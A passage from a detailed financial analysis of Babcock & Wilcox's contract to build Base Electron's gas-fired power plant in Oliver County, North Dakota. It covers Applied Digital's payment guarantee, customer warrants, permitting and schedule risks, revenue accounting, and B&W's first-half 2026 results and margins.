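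Applied Digital does not appear to have used any of these exits. In its quarterly report filed on 10 August, B&W listed the important events since the end of June, including a debt redemption and a share buyback plan, but mentioned no termination payment. A $50 million payment would have nearly equaled B&W's shareholders' equity, so B&W would almost certainly have listed it.

A financing is harder to rule out than a listing, because Base Electron is private and could raise $50 million without announcing it. Applied Digital, however, would normally have to tell its own investors that such a large guarantee had ended. No qualifying financing or listing had been made public by early December, so the guarantee is probably still in force. Ending it with a payment now costs $100 million.

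Applied Digital apparently let the cheaper exit lapse, but that is weak evidence of how committed it is to the plant. It had no reason to pay $50 million to end a guarantee that it could end for free once Base Electron found investors.

### A cancellation example

Suppose Base Electron cancels in 2028, when it owes B&W $300 million for unpaid work and canceled orders, and has $20 million left. What B&W recovers depends on the guarantee:

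| State of the guarantee | Base Electron pays | Applied Digital pays | B&W's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force, and Applied Digital honors it in full | $20 million | $280 million | None |
| Applied Digital pays $100 million to end it | $20 million | $100 million | $180 million |
| Already ended after a listing or financing | $20 million | Nothing | $280 million |

Applied Digital would save $180 million by paying to end the guarantee, so it would probably do that unless it still wanted the plant or feared for its reputation with other suppliers.

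When the debt is smaller, the guarantee protects B&W. At the end of June 2026, Base Electron owed B&W $73.9 million. If Base Electron had collapsed then with $20 million left to pay B&W, Applied Digital would have owed the remaining debt of about $54 million, which is less than the $100 million it would have had to pay to leave the guarantee. Without the guarantee, B&W would have lost that $54 million.

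A $300 million debt is unlikely but possible. B&W expects to earn about $1.5 billion from its present backlog after 2027, mostly from Base Electron. If the work lasts until 2030, that is roughly $500 million a year, so $300 million is about seven months of work. B&W would normally stop work well before going seven months without payment, so a debt this large would probably include charges for canceled equipment.

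B&W could reduce its loss in other ways. North Dakota lets unpaid builders claim a lien on property they have improved, though a lien on an empty site is not worth much. B&W might also find another buyer for finished boiler parts. Subcontractors could bear some of the loss if their contracts let B&W delay paying them until its customer pays. B&W's unpaid bills to suppliers rose by about $100 million in the first half of 2026, so suppliers were already financing part of its work.

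Even so, B&W could not easily absorb a shortfall of $280 million. It had $308.6 million of unrestricted cash at the end of June, but it planned to spend $61.4 million of that redeeming debt in August and up to $50 million buying back shares. Its shareholders' equity was only $57.4 million. A loss that large would revive the doubts about its survival that management had resolved in 2025.

The project could also stop if B&W failed, and Base Electron would then have to find another builder partway through the job. Owners often protect themselves with a surety bond, under which an insurer pays if the builder does not finish. B&W's bonds for all its customers totaled $246.1 million at the end of June, slightly less than at the end of 2025. Even if all of them covered Base Electron, they would equal only about a tenth of the contract price.

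### Where Base Electron's money comes from

Neither B&W nor Applied Digital has identified who owns the roughly 90% of Base Electron that Applied Digital does not own. Bryant Riley's seat on the board does not show that BRC invested in Base Electron.

Base Electron had paid B&W some money by the end of June, but no more than about $59 million. That figure is the $131.7 million of revenue B&W had recorded from the project, plus $1.5 million it had received in advance for later work, minus the $73.9 million Base Electron still owed. The amount paid could be lower because B&W may not yet have billed for all the work behind the revenue. The unpaid $73.9 million equaled a little over two months of work at the spring rate, so it could consist largely of recent invoices and does not show that Base Electron was late.

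B&W has not disclosed whether the $59 million came from Base Electron's investors, Applied Digital or someone else. Whoever paid it will have to pay much more soon. At the end of June, B&W expected to earn about $1.08 billion from its backlog by the end of 2027. Its other contracts made up only about $300 million of the backlog, so even if B&W finished all of them first, at least $700 million of the work done by then would be for Base Electron.

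Lenders commonly put up 60% to 80% of the cost of a new power plant and expect repayment from the plant's income rather than from its owners. If Base Electron borrowed 70% of the $2.4 billion, it would take on $1.68 billion of debt and need $720 million from shareholders. Applied Digital received its stake in return for the guarantee, so most of the shareholders' money would probably have to come from others. Base Electron had not announced any project debt by early December.

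The lenders would first want to know who will buy the electricity. On a 20-year loan at 8% interest, payments on $1.68 billion would come to about $171 million a year. If the plant ran at full output for 8,000 hours a year, that would be $18 per megawatt-hour. Fuel would add $30 with gas at $3 per million Btu. Base Electron would therefore need about $48 per megawatt-hour before paying staff, maintaining the boilers or giving shareholders any return. Lenders would be taking a large risk if the plant had to earn that in the open market against cheaper plants.

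A long-term purchase agreement with Applied Digital would remove much of that risk, but the two companies have not announced one. Lenders also tend to wait for the main permits, which Base Electron did not have in November. In the meantime, its shareholders or Applied Digital have to keep paying B&W. B&W therefore most needs the guarantee in the coming year, but a first round of fundraising could allow Applied Digital to end it in that time.

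### The customer warrants

To win the order, B&W gave its customer warrants to buy 10.46 million B&W shares at $4.11 each. Applied Digital now splits the warrants equally with Base Electron.

The table shows how much the holders could have made by exercising the warrants and immediately selling the shares, before taxes and selling costs. The August and November share prices come from FinancialContent and Garza.

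| Date in 2026 | B&W share price | Profit on all the warrants | Base Electron's half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | $13.29 | $96 million | $48 million |
| Mid-May | about $18.50 | $151 million | $75 million |
| 4 August | $10.24 | $64 million | $32 million |
| 9 November | $3.58 | None | None |

In May, Base Electron's warrants were worth more than everything it had paid B&W by the end of June, so it could in principle have covered its early bills by exercising them and selling the shares. But B&W still valued the full number of warrants in its 30 June accounts, so neither holder seems to have exercised any by then. With B&W's shares at $3.58, Base Electron can no longer raise money this way.

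The warrants B&W granted work partly as a discount on the contract. B&W valued them at about $72.5 million when it granted them and is deducting that amount from its revenue over the life of the contract. The discount is 3% of the $2.4 billion price, or about a sixth of the fixed fee. B&W deducted the first $4.1 million in the first half of 2026.

B&W also has to record changes in the warrants' value as its share price moves. It took a $70.2 million charge in the first quarter because the stock had risen, then reversed $5.9 million of that in the second. The net charge of $64.4 million accounts for all of B&W's loss for the half-year. Added to the original $72.5 million, it gives the $136.9 million liability B&W showed on 30 June.

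That liability is now badly out of date. A standard option-pricing formula, using B&W's June assumptions and a share price of $3.58, values the warrants at roughly $31 million, about $106 million less than the recorded liability. The warrants are still worth something because they run until late 2032 and the stock could recover. B&W would record the drop as a gain, but the gain would not reflect any improvement in its business.

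B&W leaves both the discount and the changes in value out of adjusted EBITDA, its preferred measure of profit, because neither involves cash. That is reasonable for the changes in value, which reverse when the stock falls, but harder to justify for the discount. Cutting the price by $72.5 million instead would have lowered adjusted EBITDA by the same amount.

B&W's other shareholders bear the cost of the warrants. The holders would exercise them only if the stock was worth more than the exercise price. If they exercised all of them, B&W would receive $43 million and issue about 7% more shares. Three-quarters of the warrants vested when Base Electron signed the contract, and none depended on its paying for the work. If the project stopped now, Applied Digital and Base Electron could keep them, while B&W would probably have to write off the remaining discount, which was $68.4 million at the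 end of June.

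## What has been built and earned so far

Construction of the Base Electron plant had not begun by early December 2026, and Base Electron hoped to break ground in spring 2027. The work so far consisted of drawings, orders and any parts that B&W and its suppliers had finished. B&W had already recorded $131.7 million of revenue from the project by the end of June 2026, because engineering and manufacturing can begin long before construction.

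### The site and its permits

Base Electron wants to build in Oliver County, in central North Dakota, where Minnkota's coal-fired station has run for decades. By August it had applied for a conditional use permit, which a county grants for projects that its zoning rules do not automatically allow. The county can attach conditions on matters such as noise or truck traffic. Its decision matters because state regulators cannot approve a power plant site that breaks local zoning rules.

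The plant also needs two main state permits, and Base Electron had neither in November. The Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, must issue a certificate of site compatibility for any gas-fired plant of 50 megawatts or more. It holds a public hearing in the county and normally has six months to decide once an application is complete. If Base Electron applied in December, a full review would end in June 2027, slightly too late for a spring groundbreaking.

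The other is an air permit from the Department of Environmental Quality. Federal law requires a detailed review of any large steam plant that could emit more than 100 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, and Base Electron's boilers would probably emit several times that much even with good controls. The department has to assess those controls, model the effect on local air and take public comments. The process can take up to a year. Until the permit is issued, an owner can usually level the ground but cannot lay the boilers' foundations. Basin Electric did the work in that order at its Bison plant.

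Gas supply could also delay the project. At full output the plant would burn about 278 million cubic feet a day, roughly 8% of North Dakota's production. The state has plenty of gas, but most of the wells are in the northwest. Basin Electric is building its Bison plant near them, while Base Electron needs pipeline capacity to bring gas to the center of the state. A new interstate pipeline needs federal approval and often takes several years to plan and build, so the gas could arrive after the boilers.

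Local opposition has so far focused on data centers, and the Oliver County commission imposed a moratorium on them early in 2026. Power plants are more familiar to residents because the county already has one. But opponents of Applied Digital's proposed data center also have a reason to fight the plant that would support it.

### Why 2028 is out of reach

B&W has moved its target from 2028 to 2030, and the original date is no longer plausible. The company planned to start most of the site construction in early 2027, which would leave less than two years before the end of 2028, but Base Electron expects construction to take about three and a half years.

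Much of that time goes into assembling the boilers. A 300-megawatt boiler is too large to ship whole, so factories make tubes, wall panels and other sections, and boilermakers weld them together at the site. B&W has factories in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Finishing the parts early would help, but the site work would still take years, and boilermakers are in short supply.

B&W's revenue forecast also rules out opening the plant in 2028. At the end of June, Babcock & Wilcox expected to earn $403.8 million from its whole backlog in the rest of 2026 and $674.5 million in 2027. Even if all of that came from Base Electron, about half of the $2.4 billion contract would remain at the start of 2028. If B&W finished its other orders first, the remainder would be closer to $1.5 billion. To open the plant in 2028, B&W would have to complete all the remaining work that year, compared with about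 $100 million in the spring quarter of 2026.

The new date is achievable but leaves little room for delay. Three and a half years from the spring of 2027 ends in the fall of 2030, so a six-month wait for permits or gas would push the opening into 2031. Bison's schedule is no faster, with about four years from the first grading to the end of 2029, when its first unit should be running. B&W might still start some of Base Electron's four units before the others, which would give Applied Digital part of the power sooner.

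### How revenue can come before construction

B&W records revenue from Base Electron as it does the work, rather than when it hands over a finished plant. Builders usually measure progress by comparing their costs so far with the total they expect, a method called percentage-of-completion accounting.

Suppose a company agrees to build a plant for a fixed $120 million and expects to spend $100 million. In the first year it spends $20 million on engineering and boiler parts. That is 20% of the expected cost, so it records 20% of the price, or $24 million, as revenue. It reports a $4 million profit before construction has started on the site.

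In the second year the builder spends another $35 million, but wages rise and it now expects the whole job to cost $110 million:

| | Costs to date | Expected total cost | Share complete | Revenue to date | Profit to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | $20 million | $100 million | 20% | $24 million | $4 million |
| End of year 2 | $55 million | $110 million | 50% | $60 million | $5 million |

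In the second year, the builder records $36 million of revenue but only $1 million of profit. The higher estimate halves the profit on the whole job, so the builder must reverse part of the profit it reported in the first year. One bad forecast can therefore cut a quarter's profit sharply even while revenue is growing.

Most of Base Electron's contract is cost-plus, so it is less exposed to that problem unless the $2.4 billion is a ceiling. Early profit may still be low, because accounting rules can require a builder to record no profit on expensive equipment it buys from another manufacturer. That might apply to the Siemens Energy turbines.

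None of this depends on when the customer pays. A builder can record revenue months before it sends a bill, and it can receive money before earning it.

### Results for the first half of 2026

The table gives Babcock & Wilcox's results in millions of dollars. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals in the August report minus the second-quarter figures. The table does not include the third-quarter results, which the company published on 9 November.

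| | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 148.6 | 138.9 | 214.4 | 319.7 |
| From Base Electron | 0 | 0 | 31.0 | 100.7 |
| From other work | 148.6 | 138.9 | 183.4 | 219.0 |
| Gross profit | 27.8 | 41.5 | 43.5 | 46.6 |
| Gross margin | 18.7% | 29.9% | 20.3% | 14.6% |
| Operating income | –1.8 | 7.0 | –1.7 | 11.8 |
| Net income | –22.0 | –58.5 | –76.9 | 14.3 |

B&W's second-quarter revenue was 130% higher than a year earlier. Base Electron accounted for a little over half of the increase, and revenue from B&W's other work grew by 58%. Analysts had expected total revenue of $197 million, according to Garza. B&W beat that forecast by $123 million, which is more than the revenue it recorded from Base Electron in the quarter.

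B&W's revenue from the Base Electron project more than tripled between the first and second quarters, partly because the first quarter included less than five weeks under the full contract, which B&W signed on 26 February. If B&W kept up its second-quarter rate, it would record about $333 million from the project in 2026. That is 14% of the contract price, near the top of the 10% to 15% range that Kenneth Young suggested in November 2025.

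Net income is a poor measure of how the business performed in these quarters. The first-quarter loss came mostly from the rising value of the customer warrants, and the 2025 results included losses from businesses that B&W has since sold or closed. Operating income, which excludes both, improved modestly.

B&W's preferred measure, adjusted EBITDA, rose 57% to $21.8 million in the second quarter, according to The Motley Fool's *B&W (BW) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). About $3 million of the $8 million increase came from leaving out the discount B&W gave through the warrants. B&W also raised the top of the full-year target range it set in March by $5 million, making the new range $80 million to $105 million. Four quarters like the second would total about $87 million, toward the bottom of that range.

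A B&W director paid $9.50 a share on 13 August, three days after B&W published these results, but by early November the stock had closed at $3.25. None of the press releases B&W issued in between explains the fall. The third-quarter results may have lifted the price. BRC paid $4.98 a share on 11 November, about 39% more than the stock traded for on the day B&W published those results.

### Why the margin halved

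B&W's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of the work, fell from 29.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 14.6% a year later. Gross profit still rose, but only by $5.2 million on $180.9 million of additional revenue, or less than $3 for every extra $100.

The comparison exaggerates the decline because spring 2025 was unusually profitable. Over the first half of the year, the margin fell from 24.1% to 16.9%.

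Base Electron explains less than half of the second-quarter fall in B&W's gross margin, although this large cost-plus job arrived just as the margin dropped. B&W does not publish its margin on the contract, but it should not lose money on cost-plus work. If B&W made nothing on Base Electron, its $46.6 million of gross profit came entirely from $219.0 million of other revenue, a margin of 21.3%, compared with 29.9% a year earlier. If it made 10% on Base Electron, the margin on everything else was only 16.7%.

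This is partly because B&W's other work has changed. Parts revenue stayed at about $60 million, but its share of total revenue fell from 44% to 19%. Construction revenue rose from $41.8 million to $102.9 million. Replacement parts usually earn much more profit per dollar of revenue than construction, which involves large payments for labor and subcontractors.

The national shortage of skilled workers made construction work even less profitable, and Babcock & Wilcox reported "lower than expected productivity on certain job sites". Those sites belonged to other projects, since Base Electron had no construction site yet. B&W did not say how much of the decline in margin came from labor versus the change in its mix of work.

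The low margin matters more to shareholders than its cause. B&W's overhead was about $33 million a quarter, almost the same as a year earlier, so even a small gain in gross profit raised operating income. But if large projects keep adding revenue at a 3% margin, B&W could double its revenue without earning much more. The fixed fee should give the Base Electron project a considerably higher margin over its life, unless much of the fee pays for engineering.

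### Revenue, cash and the critics' claim

B&W recorded $131.7 million in revenue from the contract in six months, and Base Electron paid for some of it. Accounting rules also allow a company to record revenue from a contract only if it considers payment probable. Wolfpack and the shareholders suing B&W questioned whether the contract would ever bring in the revenue that B&W advertised. The strongest version of this claim, that B&W would never record any revenue from it, is now wrong.

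B&W's own managers made that judgment, however, and the half-year accounts are unaudited. The auditors' opinion on the 2026 accounts should come with the annual report in early 2027. If Base Electron could not pay, B&W would have to write off the unpaid bills.

Cash is stronger evidence than revenue, but Base Electron had paid at most $59 million by the end of June, about 45% of the revenue B&W had recorded. A gap of that size is normal early in a fast-growing project, but it would be worrying if the unpaid bills kept growing while the work did not.

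The same gap appears in the accounts for the whole company, where operations produced only $0.4 million of cash on revenue of $534.1 million in the first half of 2026. Without a $100.3 million increase in B&W's unpaid bills to suppliers, operations would have used about $100 million of cash. The large increase in B&W's cash came from investors, who paid $259.8 million for new shares.

The revenue is also a poor guide to whether anyone will finish the plant. B&W has recorded 5.5% of the contract price as revenue, but this does not measure how much of the plant has been built in Oliver County. Engineering and factory work can continue for some time without permits. If B&W made most of the boiler parts and Siemens Energy made the turbines, B&W could record several hundred million dollars in revenue for a plant that the county then refused to allow.

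Even so, a customer that didn't want the electricity would have little reason to let those costs build up. Base Electron was still promoting the project locally in November, and B&W had announced no cancellation or suspension in its press releases up to 21 November.

### Turbines for customers not yet signed

B&W needs more large projects because it is finishing its other work faster than it is winning new orders. Apart from Base Electron, it won about $263 million of new orders in the first half of 2026 and recorded $402 million of revenue, so the backlog fell from about $440 million to about $300 million.

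B&W's pipeline of potential contracts grew by more than 17% in the first quarter, to over $14 billion, according to Babcock & Wilcox's *BW Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). B&W also said it was in discussions with other hyperscalers.

On 11 August, the day after its second-quarter results, B&W announced that Siemens Energy would start work on 20 steam turbine generator sets for data center projects. Each set produces 50 megawatts, so together they produce one gigawatt. At Base Electron's price of $2,000 per kilowatt, plants using all of them would bring B&W about $2 billion. However, smaller units may cost more per kilowatt, and some customers may want only the equipment.

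Marcellus Drilling News pointed out that B&W had not announced signed customers for all the turbines. For Base Electron, however, B&W announced the go-ahead for the turbines and the customer's full notice on the same day. Ordering early lets B&W offer faster delivery, and it can divide 20 small units among several buyers. But if too few customers sign, B&W may have to pay Siemens Energy for turbines it cannot use or for canceling them, with no customer to reimburse it. B&W's announcement did not include the turbines' price or the cancellation terms.

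By 21 November B&W had not announced the second data center contract that Young expected before the end of 2026. Its largest new award since August was an air quality control project worth about $130 million, awarded only on a limited notice. In June it had also agreed to help a company called TerraSpark develop a 1.6-gigawatt coal-fired plant in West Virginia, but it did not announce a construction contract for the plant.
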